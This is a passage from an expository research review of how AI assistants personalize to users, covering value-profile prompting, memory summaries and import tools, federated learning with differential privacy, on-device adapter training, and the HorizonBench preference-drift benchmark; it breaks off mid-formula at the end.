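POPI writes one summary and uses it for every request, whereas *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) selects different information for each request. The user profile comes from a 57-question survey that measures how much a person cares about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. Each value gets a score u, which is positive if it matters more to her than her values do on average and negative if it matters less.

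When she asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance r to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers:

s = u × r

It puts the two values with the highest products into the prompt. It can also name up to two relevant values that she cares about less than average, with an instruction to give them less weight.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job far from her elderly parents, and that her scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

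| Value | Importance to her (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Personal security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The prompt would include instructions for the model to emphasise achievement and caring and to give security less weight. It would leave out tradition, her strongest value, because its relevance rating is zero.

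Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on invented dilemmas, using the profiles of 152 people chosen from a representative American sample of 959. An AI judge rated the values each answer expressed, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order in the person's profile. The average rank correlation was 0.13 both with no personal information and with demographic traits such as age and politics. It rose to 0.29 with the full value profile, 0.37 with only the selected values, and 0.52 when adapters were added. The researchers trained one adapter for each value and combined the ones a user needed, so 19 adapters could serve everybody.

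A relevant selection of information about the user was therefore more useful than more information. But human readers noticed only a small change, rating how strongly answers expressed the selected values at 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for answers without personal information. The AI judge also rated the adapter version lower for logic, at 3.41 out of 5 compared with 4.00 for the plain model, although human raters saw a smaller drop.

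The study also doesn't establish that people would prefer this advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured agreement with the profile because how much people like an answer also depends on qualities other than its values. That is a reasonable way to test the method, but a person who cares a lot about achievement may want advice that questions its importance. Advice that always follows her existing values could agree with her too readily.

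### Viewing, correcting and moving notes

ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers about them, and they can type corrections into it. Below some answers, a "Sources" list shows which chats, notes, files or emails contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary leaves some things out and that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer, so users can't confirm that they have seen all the notes.

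Deleting a remembered fact is harder than editing it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the original information. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the note, the chat where she mentioned it, and any copy in her files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A temporary chat doesn't create notes unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

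Automatic updating can also take control away from people who wrote their notes with care. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that the change was disruptive because they had used their saved notes as settings rather than casual background. Some accounts can still switch back to the old list. For a fixed rule about Monday mornings, custom instructions are probably safer than either, since the user writes them herself.

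Google added a similar summary to its Gemini assistant in November 2026. Users can view, edit and delete what Gemini remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Google officially offers the summary to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, though it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country.

People can now also take their notes to another company. Anthropic opened an import tool to free users of Claude in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool* (2026). The tool is mainly a prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The user pastes it into her old assistant, which lists everything it has stored about her, and she copies the list into Claude. Users can also move Claude's notes to another assistant, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains.

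Google launched its own version later that month. Google's *Make the switch* also lets users import their entire chat history as a ZIP file. Users have to move the data by hand because, as Android Authority points out, there is no direct link between the companies. Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* listed the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google has since brought it to British users.

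A transfer like this depends on the old assistant to produce a complete and accurate list. Anthropic's prompt tells the assistant to use the user's own words where possible and omit nothing, but the user can't easily check whether it did. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Dash and colleagues' results suggest that this objection is too strong for most saved notes, which stayed close to what people had written. It is fair for the rest, and the new assistant would receive those guesses in the same list as the facts.

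### Text notes or numbers?

Users can move notes between companies because any language model can use text. A numerical profile, such as PReF's list of weights, only has meaning together with the features that one developer's system has learned, so the same numbers would mean something else or nothing in another system.

Text is also much easier to correct. If the colleague starts reading drafts on Tuesday, the user can change one word in the note. With PReF, she would have to make new comparisons until the weights changed. But the effect of a corrected note is harder to predict. Raising a weight by 1 changes a message's score by a known amount, whereas a sentence in a prompt may have no effect or affect more cases than intended. Text is a poor way to set a threshold, because "only show me important mail" leaves open how important the mail must be.

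Numbers can also capture preferences that a user has never put into words, though this advantage is smaller if a model like POPI's can put them into words for her. When Chen and colleagues trained the generator as well, POPI's answers beat ordinary ones 64% of the time on explanations, 88% on reviews and 70% on role-play, compared with 51%, 68% and 65% for LoRE, which uses numerical profiles. The users were again simulated, so the comparison doesn't settle which method would work better for real people.

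Numerical profiles take less computation to use than written summaries. LoRE's profile took up one token's space, while POPI's summaries took between 53 and 321. For an assistant that sorts 100 emails a day, a 53-token summary adds a manageable 5,300 or so tokens a day. Adding the 3,175 tokens of past choices to each email would take more than 317,000. PReF would avoid using the large model altogether.

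Written notes can expose private information. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who receives a written summary can read it, including an outside company whose model generates the answer. Dash and colleagues tried to keep sensitive details out of the notes by rewording users' requests. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a general question about ways to quit. More than 94% of the reworded requests no longer linked the sensitive detail to the user, but without that link, the assistant can't take the user's problem into account next time.

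## Training without collecting the user's data: federated learning and a phone

An assistant can also learn about its user without sending her history to a company's servers. Her phone already holds her messages and much of what she types, so a developer can send the model to the phone instead of collecting her data. Two studies from 2026 cover successive stages of this design. In the first, many devices jointly train a shared starting point. In the second, a single phone trains a personal model on its owner's history. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't form a working system, but together they cover most of what one would need.

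### A round of federated averaging

Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on users' devices, without collecting their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google, and the company's phone keyboard, Gboard, soon adopted it to suggest the next word. One round of training has four steps:

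1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network contact the server, which sends the current model to some of them.
2. Each phone briefly trains the model on what its owner has typed, so that the words she actually chose become more likely.
3. The phone sends back the changed weights, but not the text.
4. The server averages the results, giving more influence to phones with more data, and uses the average in the next round.

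If phone k has nₖ examples out of a total of N and ends up with weights wₖ, the new shared weights are

w = Σ (nₖ/N) wₖ

Suppose a weight starts at 0.30, and three phones with 100, 100 and 200 sentences change it to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40. The new shared value is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.375.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that Gboard's network, which had 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds over five days to train on 600 million sentences by 1.5 million users. In 16.4% of cases, its top suggestion matched the word the user typed, compared with 13.0% for an older statistical model. A similar network trained on a server did no better.

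This procedure changes where training happens, but everyone still gets the same weights. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, call the shared model "necessarily a consensus model". They tested whether personalizing it would improve predictions for Gboard users in the United States. Each phone trained the shared model further on the older 80% of its owner's text, tested the shared and personalized versions on the newest 20%, and reported only the accuracy figures. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. Users whose typing the shared model had predicted worst gained the most.

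Personal training can also make a model worse, as it did for many users when Wang and colleagues made each training step ten times larger. They therefore proposed that a phone use its personal model only if that model beat the shared one on text left out of training, which the phone can check by itself.

### Differential privacy in Gboard

Training can reveal what a user typed even when the phone sends only model updates. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker could recover words with high accuracy, and often whole sentences, from the updates of Gboard's next-word model. The finished model may also memorise something that only one person typed, such as a phone number.

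Google uses a different protection against each risk. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of many phones' updates but no single one. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. In Gboard it covers everything on a phone. For any set S of models that training might produce,

P(model in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without her data) + δ

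The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how training protects users' privacy. Each phone shrinks its update if the update's overall size exceeds a limit C. The server then adds random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to the sum of the updates. A timer keeps each phone from taking part too often, since every extra contribution reveals a little more about the user's data.

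In one British English training run, at least 6,500 phones took part in each round. The clipping limit C let a single phone change any weight in the sum by at most about 5. The noise multiplier z was 7, so the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of about 35. Averaging over 6,500 phones reduces that to about 0.005. The model can still learn patterns common to many people, partly because the server correlates the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out.

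The first Gboard model with such a guarantee, which Google announced in 2022, suggests words to people typing in Spanish. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, put its privacy loss at 0.81 on a related scale, compared with 2.63 for the 2020 US Census. By July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a guarantee, according to Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*.

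The guarantees vary widely in strength. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models. At the lowest value, one person's data can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at the highest, about 880,000 times. The weakest guarantee therefore provides little assurance on its own, although these are worst-case limits and actual leakage may be far smaller.

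Differential privacy limits what the shared model can learn from any one person, so the model can't be expected to pick up a preference that only one person has. That preference has to be learned afterwards, on that person's own phone.

### How opposed preferences cancel out

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, studied which kind of shared model is the best starting point for that second stage. They simulated 40 users with opposed tastes. Each comparison was either between an elementary answer and a PhD-level one, or between a humorous answer and one without humor. The users formed four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes, so they split evenly on every comparison.

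Kim and colleagues trained reward models in three ways, then trained a copy for each simulated user further on that user's choices. The table shows how often the models predicted users' choices correctly.

| Starting point | Before personal training | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| One model per group, pooled data | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| One model, federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% |

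The federated model started at chance and, after ten steps, outperformed the models built for each group, even though those required knowing the groups in advance. The shared stage was essential, since in a related test, users who trained alone from the original language model reached only 58% after 80 steps.

To predict whether a user will choose a humorous answer or a serious one, a model has to detect which answer is funnier and account for whether this user likes humour. Averaging the phones' updates reinforces the ability to detect humour, which every phone's model needs whatever its owner's taste, but it cancels out the preferences themselves, because some users like humour and others don't.

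In a simplified version, the difference between two answers' scores is f × s, where f is how strongly the model detects humour and s is positive for users who like it. Every phone returns f = 2, but half return s = 1 and half return s = −1. The averages are f = 2 and s = 0, so the shared model can detect humour but predicts 50% for every choice. If a few local training steps then raise s to 0.5 for a user who likes humour, the score difference becomes 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the user prefers the funnier answer.

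Pooled training mixes the conflicting choices in every batch. The resulting model was often confident and wrong. When it mispredicted a choice, its scores differed by about 16 on average, compared with 2.3 for the federated model, and ten steps were rarely enough to reverse such a large difference. The federated model's advantage also grew when phones trained for longer before each round of averaging, and it mostly disappeared when Kim and colleagues made the training steps ten times smaller. Both results fit the explanation, because each phone has to learn to detect humour before averaging can preserve that ability.

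A company that held everyone's choices, however, could run the same averaging procedure on its own servers and get the same 93.5%, so the 52.2% isn't evidence that collecting data makes a model worse. The pooled model was also a weak baseline because it ignored who had made each choice. Variational preference learning does use that information, and Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a federated version of it in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*.

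### Why a minority can lose out

The cancellation depends on equal numbers of phones returning each value. If 30 phones return s = 1 and only 10 return s = −1, the average is 0.5, and the next round starts from a model that already favours the majority's preference. Over many rounds, the model can come to predict that preference with very high confidence.

Kim and colleagues tested this with two groups of 15 users who wanted elementary answers and two groups of 5 who wanted PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds of federated training, the model was right 61.80% of the time, and after ten steps of personal training, 61.75%. Where it was wrong, its scores now differed by 27 on average. Personal training moved nearly all of these predictions in the right direction, but only 2% became correct within ten steps, compared with 92% when the groups were equal.

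Before personal training, accuracy ranged from 98% for users who wanted elementary, humorous answers to about 10% for those who wanted neither. The other large group, which wanted elementary answers without humour, also improved slowly. The shared model had apparently favoured humour as well as elementary answers, although users were evenly divided on humour, so group size doesn't fully explain the failure.

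The proposed remedy is to sample the groups equally. In each round, the server picked one user from each group and a fifth user at random. Accuracy then rose from 54.95% to 92.35% in ten local steps.

A real service wouldn't know the groups, so Kim and colleagues' full method, FedGD, has to find them first:

1. The server trains several temporary models. Every 20 rounds, each user joins the one that best predicts choices she has set aside for testing.
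2. After half the rounds, the server fixes the groups, discards the temporary models and trains a new shared model, with each group having equal influence.
3. Each user trains her own copy of that model.

FedGD found the four simulated groups exactly. Its accuracy was still between 91.0% and 92.8% when it could form only two or three groups, because a rough division was enough to restore the balance.

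More training reduced the problem even without this remedy. When plain federated averaging ran for 400 rounds instead of 200, it reached 90.55% after ten local steps and matched FedGD at about 94% after 80. In this test, unequal groups slowed learning but did not prevent it. The delay still matters on a phone because every extra step uses battery.

The simulation suits the method well because every user belongs to a clear group, has a consistent taste and supplies about 1,300 comparisons. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on data from 34 real annotators, who had each compared an average of more than 4,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. After 240 local steps, FedGD's accuracy had risen from 60.6% to 64.4%. Plain federated averaging reached 63.0%, and the pooled model 61.0%.

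The 1.4-point lead over plain averaging comes from one training run and amounts to about 24 of the 1,700 test comparisons. The lead was 1.8 and 0.9 points with two larger language models, so it is small but appeared with all three. Switching from the smallest model to the largest improved FedGD's accuracy by about 8 points, far more than the sampling method did. The annotators also agreed with one another enough for the shared models to start at about 61%, which left less disagreement for averaging to cancel.

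In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) still train a separate starting point for each group of users with compatible updates, then adapt it with only 20 examples per user. Their users differ in how much they value qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, a milder conflict than wanting opposite things. In an early test, joint training produced a better range of trade-offs between those qualities than training each user's model alone. This supports sharing data between users, but it doesn't show whether grouping them works better than using a single starting point.

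### Fitting the training onto a phone

Kim and colleagues simulated their devices on desktop and workstation graphics cards. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, measured what personal training requires on a real phone, an iPhone 17 Pro. The phone has 12 GB of memory, but iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 GB. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 GB in the usual 16-bit format, and ordinary training needs several times more. Three techniques reduced the memory needed.

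Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to build an adapter. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 2,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,000 columns. Together they contain 32,000 weights, 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so the phone needs extra memory only for them. Each step still passes through the whole frozen model in both directions, so LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic.

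Quantization stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits, each weight is stored as one of 16 codes. Every group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset, which turn the codes back into numbers. With a scale of 0.01 and an offset of −0.08, the code 11 stands for 0.01 × 11 − 0.08 = 0.03. Quantizing to 4 bits reduces the model to about a quarter of its 16-bit size.

Training normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, which are used later to calculate changes to the weights. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only the input to each block of the network and recalculating the rest. For texts of 256 tokens, this lowered the phone's peak memory use from 4.7 to 2.4 GB. iOS ended the training at 512 tokens without checkpointing, and most of the records were longer than that. Checkpointing let the phone handle 1,024 tokens but reduced training speed by about a fifth.

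Geyko and colleagues then trained adapters on people's past product reviews. The model predicted the star rating of each review and went through the whole review history three times. The table shows the runs on battery power.

| Reviews in the history | Charge at the start | Training time | Battery used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 85% | 1.7 hours | 47% | Finished |
| 550 | 85% | 3.0 hours | 79% | Shut down 96% of the way through |
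| 550 | 100% | 3.1 hours | 80% | Finished |
| 987 | 100% | 3.6 hours | 93% | Shut down 55% of the way through |

The phone also slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up. Pausing to let it cool lost more time than it saved. Some of the inefficiency came from software designed for running models rather than training them. When Geyko and colleagues repaired a faulty component in Apple's MLX software, training on the 405 reviews used a third less energy.

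Charging solves the battery problem, and the phone finished the 987 reviews in a little over seven hours while plugged in. But iOS let the app use the graphics processor only while the app was open and the screen was on, so a person couldn't start the training at bedtime and lock the phone.

Energy use rose in proportion to the amount of text, at about 0.04 joules per token. A full charge was enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens, or about 430,000 tokens of history with three passes over it. If an email averages 500 tokens and a person gets 100 a day, that is less than nine days of mail. A phone assistant for email would therefore need to train on a selection of the mail, or train while the phone is charging.

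### What the personal adapters improved

Geyko and colleagues measured quality on seven tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. Each test item comes with past items from the same person. For example, the model has to tag a film as that person would, or title a researcher's new paper given her earlier ones. Before any personal training, the model already had an adapter trained to do the task on many other users' data.

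| Task | Measure | Shared adapter | With a personal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, trained on a server | Accuracy | 36.1% | 48.8% |
| Movie tagging, trained on the phone | Accuracy | 36.6% | 48.6% |
| News categories | Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| Citation identification | Accuracy | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Rating prediction | Average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| News headlines | Word overlap | 0.158 | 0.159 |
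| Tweet paraphrases | Word overlap | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Paper titles | Word overlap | 0.494 | 0.486 |

The phone matched the server on movie tagging, the only task that Geyko and colleagues tested on both. It was also the only task with a large gain. That gain came mostly from using the user's own history, which added 12.7 points on the server, while an adapter trained on somebody else's history added 1.2.

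Most people gained much less than 12 points. That figure weights every test question equally, and people with long histories supplied more of the questions. When users are weighted equally instead, the phone's adapters gained 2.7 points. The eight people with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while the groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4.

Long histories thus improve the model most and use the most battery, but Geyko and colleagues measured these two effects on different tasks. The movie-tagging histories had a median of 36 records and took about three minutes to train on. The histories that drained the battery came from rating prediction, which had only about one test question per user. It is therefore unclear how much training on 405 reviews, which uses half a battery charge, improves the model for that user.

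Adding text about the user to the prompt, as ChatGPT does with its notes, takes less computation than training a personal adapter. In a separate test on new users, Geyko and colleagues gave the shared adapter four relevant records from each person's past, which raised accuracy from 47% to 55% on movie tagging and from 54% to 72% on citation identification. A phone could use both methods, since the personal adapters in the table also had one past record in the prompt.

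### Generating an adapter without training it

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained one at Google to generate a personal adapter in a single pass. The phone's language model converts eight examples of the user's writing into a list of numbers that describes the user. Small additional networks then convert that list into the adapter's matrices. The phone does no training and can delete the additional networks afterwards.

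Each matrix in the adapter is a mixture of learned building blocks, and 16 numbers calculated from the user's examples determine the mixture. These numbers play much the same role as a user's weights in PReF.

The table gives results for a model with 1 billion parameters. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words the generated text shares with what the person wrote.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
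|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.2 |
| Shared adapter, examples in the prompt | 32.6 | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| Personal training | 33.3 | 26.8 | 41.3 |
| Hypernetwork | 34.1 | 27.7 | 41.7 |

The hypernetwork did best, though by a point or less. It improved scores for 77% of users on reviews and 79% on Reddit posts, but only 55% on paper titles. When Augenstein and colleagues gave it another person's reviews, the score fell to 31.9, below the shared adapter's, so the hypernetwork was using personal information.

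The comparison put personal training at a disadvantage by limiting it to two steps on eight examples. Augenstein and colleagues chose that amount because phone apps often have little data about a user. In Geyko and colleagues' study, training brought large gains only with a hundred or more records. A hypernetwork may therefore suit a new user until she has built up enough history for training.

Augenstein and colleagues also consider training a current language model on a phone infeasible. But Geyko and colleagues have shown that it is possible with a 3-billion-parameter model, although an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on texts longer than about 256 tokens. The hypernetwork avoids the computing demands of training on the phone, but Augenstein and colleagues ran their experiments on accelerator clusters and haven't measured how much time or battery it uses on a phone.

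A more basic limit is that the hypernetwork, like PReF, depends on what it has learned from other people. Augenstein and colleagues therefore expect it to underserve an "iconoclastic" user who resembles none of them, and they think only training on her own data would help her much. The colleague who reads drafts on Monday may be such a user. Her phone could learn that habit from its record of the emails she opened and ignored, if the record contained enough examples.

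### How private the two stages would be

The personal stage has the stronger claim to privacy because the phone trains on its owner's history and sends nothing to a server, so there is no update to intercept. However, the adapter has no formal privacy guarantee. It could memorise a private detail and reproduce it in a draft to someone else, and backing up the adapter online would put a copy outside the phone.

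The shared stage requires more trust from users. Differential privacy in Gboard protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but the server adds the noise after the updates arrive, so it doesn't hide individual updates from Google. Secure aggregation would, but only two of the more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues described in 2023 used it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that users and outside auditors have few ways to check what the server does.

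Their proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that can prove to a phone which program it is running. The phone would release its data only to a program with approved privacy rules. Training on a server would also make larger models more practical, since Daly and colleagues report that existing systems can reliably train only models with millions of parameters on phones. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, expected such hardware to become more important for generative AI, and Augenstein and colleagues would use it to train their hypernetwork.

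With this approach, private data may leave the phone in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues therefore want to define federated learning by the user's control over her data rather than by where the data is stored. This change is reasonable if the proof works, but it means users can no longer assume that "federated" learning keeps their data on the phone.

FedGD would make a formal privacy guarantee harder to achieve. It includes no differential privacy, and each round involved five users, far too few to hide one person's update in noise as Gboard does with 6,500. To sample groups equally, the server also has to know each phone's group, which reveals something about the owner's taste.

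Equal sampling also selects members of small groups more often. With groups of 15 and 5, each minority user took part about 2.5 times as often as each majority user. Under differential privacy, more frequent participation weakens the privacy guarantee unless the server adds more noise. Minority users, whose preferences the method is meant to protect, would therefore get either less privacy or a less accurate model.

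## HorizonBench: preferences that change

A personal adapter, a list of weights and a saved note all describe what a user wanted when the system learned it. If the colleague who reads drafts on Monday moves to a job with daily deadlines, she may want them straight away, and what the system stored about her habit will be out of date. This change in preferences over time is called preference drift. It is hard to study in real chat logs, because people rarely mention when or why their preferences changed.

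Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, avoided this problem by inventing users whose preference changes they controlled. To make the changes realistic, they first measured how often real people's preferences change.

### How often people's preferences change

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, in which they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowded places, on a seven-point scale. In each survey they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they said whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

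Of the planned events, 470 had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. For 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. That share depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

Some of this change would have occurred without any event, since people often answer the same question differently on different days. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of the calculation, which could have shown how much ratings change when nothing happens. The 17.5% is therefore the share of events followed by a large change, and the share that caused one is probably smaller. The participants were also unusual, since about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

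### Following one question through the test

In the simulation, each life event had a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it did, a language model made up the event and changed two to five related preferences to clearly different values. A short conversation then mentioned the event but not the new preferences. The new preferences sometimes appeared in later conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote the histories of 120 users. The histories cover six months and average 163,000 tokens, about as long as a 400-page book. The model under test reads one and then chooses among five replies to the user's latest message. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

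One of the users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she tells the assistant about a breakup. She wants someone to listen rather than lecture, and she likes an image about calligraphy so much that she asks for more stories like it. The assistant then describes artisans restoring a faded mural, and she tells it to keep that style next time. In October her restaurant burns and the community helps rebuild it. In November she wins a national heritage award. By the end of that month, according to the generator's records, she prefers step-by-step plans to stories.

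In December she is preparing for a radio debate about a rezoning vote that threatens her block. The night before the debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The outdated reply asks her to picture herself walking to City Hall at dawn. The correct reply gives her three things to say and tells her to write them on a card. The other three replies offer reflective questions, quick tips, and sympathy.

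All five replies suit the moment, so choosing the right one requires knowledge of Mei Ling. But it isn't obvious that a fire and an award would change someone's preference from stories to plans. The survey data determined how often and how much preferences change in the simulation, but the links between specific events and new preferences came from a language model.

### What the models got wrong

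Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

If a model's errors were unrelated to the old preference, they would spread evenly over the four wrong replies, and 25% of them would be the outdated reply. All 25 models chose the outdated reply in more than 25% of their errors, with an average of 29.2%. All 25 were also less accurate when a preference had changed, averaging 25.1% compared with 27.9% for unchanged preferences.

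The evidence supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to update their beliefs about a user. The 2.7-point accuracy gap between questions about changed and unchanged preferences is small beside the 72% of unchanged-preference questions that the models got wrong, so most of the difficulty does not come from change. The preference for outdated replies also depends on which model wrote the history. Models chose these replies in 38.2% of their errors on questions generated by o3, but in only 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is about what chance would give. The accuracy gap is more dependable, because it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three generators.

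A separate experiment with two newer models gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and kept only the conversations in each history that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This reduced the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference.

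| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so their main problem wasn't finding the evidence. Stating the change in preference added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra's gain clearly came from the information itself, because a paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference helped nearly as much, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox didn't help at all. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence added 4.6, so part of its gain may have come from something other than the information.

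Even when the change was stated explicitly, the two models missed 51% and 31% of the questions. Unclear replies explain some of these errors. When the same models saw one reply at a time and had to name the preference it fitted, they were right about 82% of the time.

### Why searching the history didn't help

Li and colleagues also tested the kind of search that memory tools use, replacing the full history with the ten turns that best matched the question. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% to 42.2% with a keyword search and to about 40% with each of two searches based on meaning. With Mem0, which writes notes as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, compared with 19.3% when it read the full history.

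The searches failed because the most important conversation, in which the user describes a life event, doesn't look relevant. When she talks about a new job or a diagnosis, she says nothing about how she likes her advice. The keyword search found this conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

An email assistant would have the same trouble. If it searches its notes for "draft reports", it will find the old note about Monday mornings but may miss the message in which the colleague mentions her new job. One remedy is to check, when the news arrives, which existing notes a new job might affect. This probably isn't easy, judging by the last row of the table. Li and colleagues told both models to record any preference that had changed and why, and the resulting notes were less useful than the conversations themselves.

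### How far the scores can be trusted

The low scores are partly due to how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They showed 45,006 candidates to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer by picking the most natural reply but keeps those where that reply is wrong, so a model can score below chance. When they kept every question that at least three of the five models had missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. Neither this score nor the lower ones are estimates of how often a real assistant would suit its user.

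The designated answers are also open to dispute. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the user's side of the life-event conversation, and asked which of the five values matched the user's current preference. All three annotators chose the designated value for 70% of the questions, and at least two did for 86.7%. For the remaining questions, about one in eight, most annotators did not choose it.

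On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the designated value, Gemini 4 Argon was right 76.2% of the time with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%. Gemini 4 Argon can evidently infer many of the preference changes that people find clear. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that current models differ a lot in this ability.

### Preferences that depend on circumstances

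A preference can also seem to change when only the circumstances have changed. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes 541 requests from 40 invented people whose stored memories conflict, including a case about email triage.

Paula owns several restaurant franchises. She misses a supplier's invoice, pays a late fee, and sets up strict triage for messages that involve money or need a decision. After a few weeks she feels in control again and turns it off. Then she misses a deadline from the franchisor, turns it back on, and drops it once the problem is solved. She repeats this a third time after nearly overlooking a message about a bank loan. Throughout, she wants her child's messages about tuition and financial aid to get through unfiltered.

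Now she asks the assistant to make sure urgent financial messages never get buried. An assistant that follows her latest choice would leave triage off, which is how she missed the earlier messages. One that turns on strict triage permanently would impose a setting she has dropped three times. Averaging her past behaviour would give a medium level of filtering that she has never chosen.

Her behaviour is quite predictable given recent events. She wants strict triage after a serious mistake and little or none when things are going well. A reward model could represent this by scoring an output as r(x, y, u, c), where c is the user's current circumstances. But the assistant may lack information about c, or about which circumstances matter.

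Greg, a wildfire firefighter in the same test, decides whether to drink based on whether he has to work the next morning. He usually drinks on Fridays and Saturdays but not during the week, so a system could easily learn a rule about weekdays instead. But he also drinks on a Wednesday when he has Thursday off, and he refuses on a Friday before an early equipment check. These choices look inconsistent under the weekday rule, and a personal reward model might treat them as noise.

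### When an assistant should ask

When the user knows the missing information, asking her may be better than making a more sophisticated guess. For Paula, Yang and colleagues suggest asking whether she would accept light, permanent monitoring of financial messages that leaves her child's messages alone. More data about her past wouldn't answer this question, since she has never tried that option.

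Asking has a cost too, so it makes sense only when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

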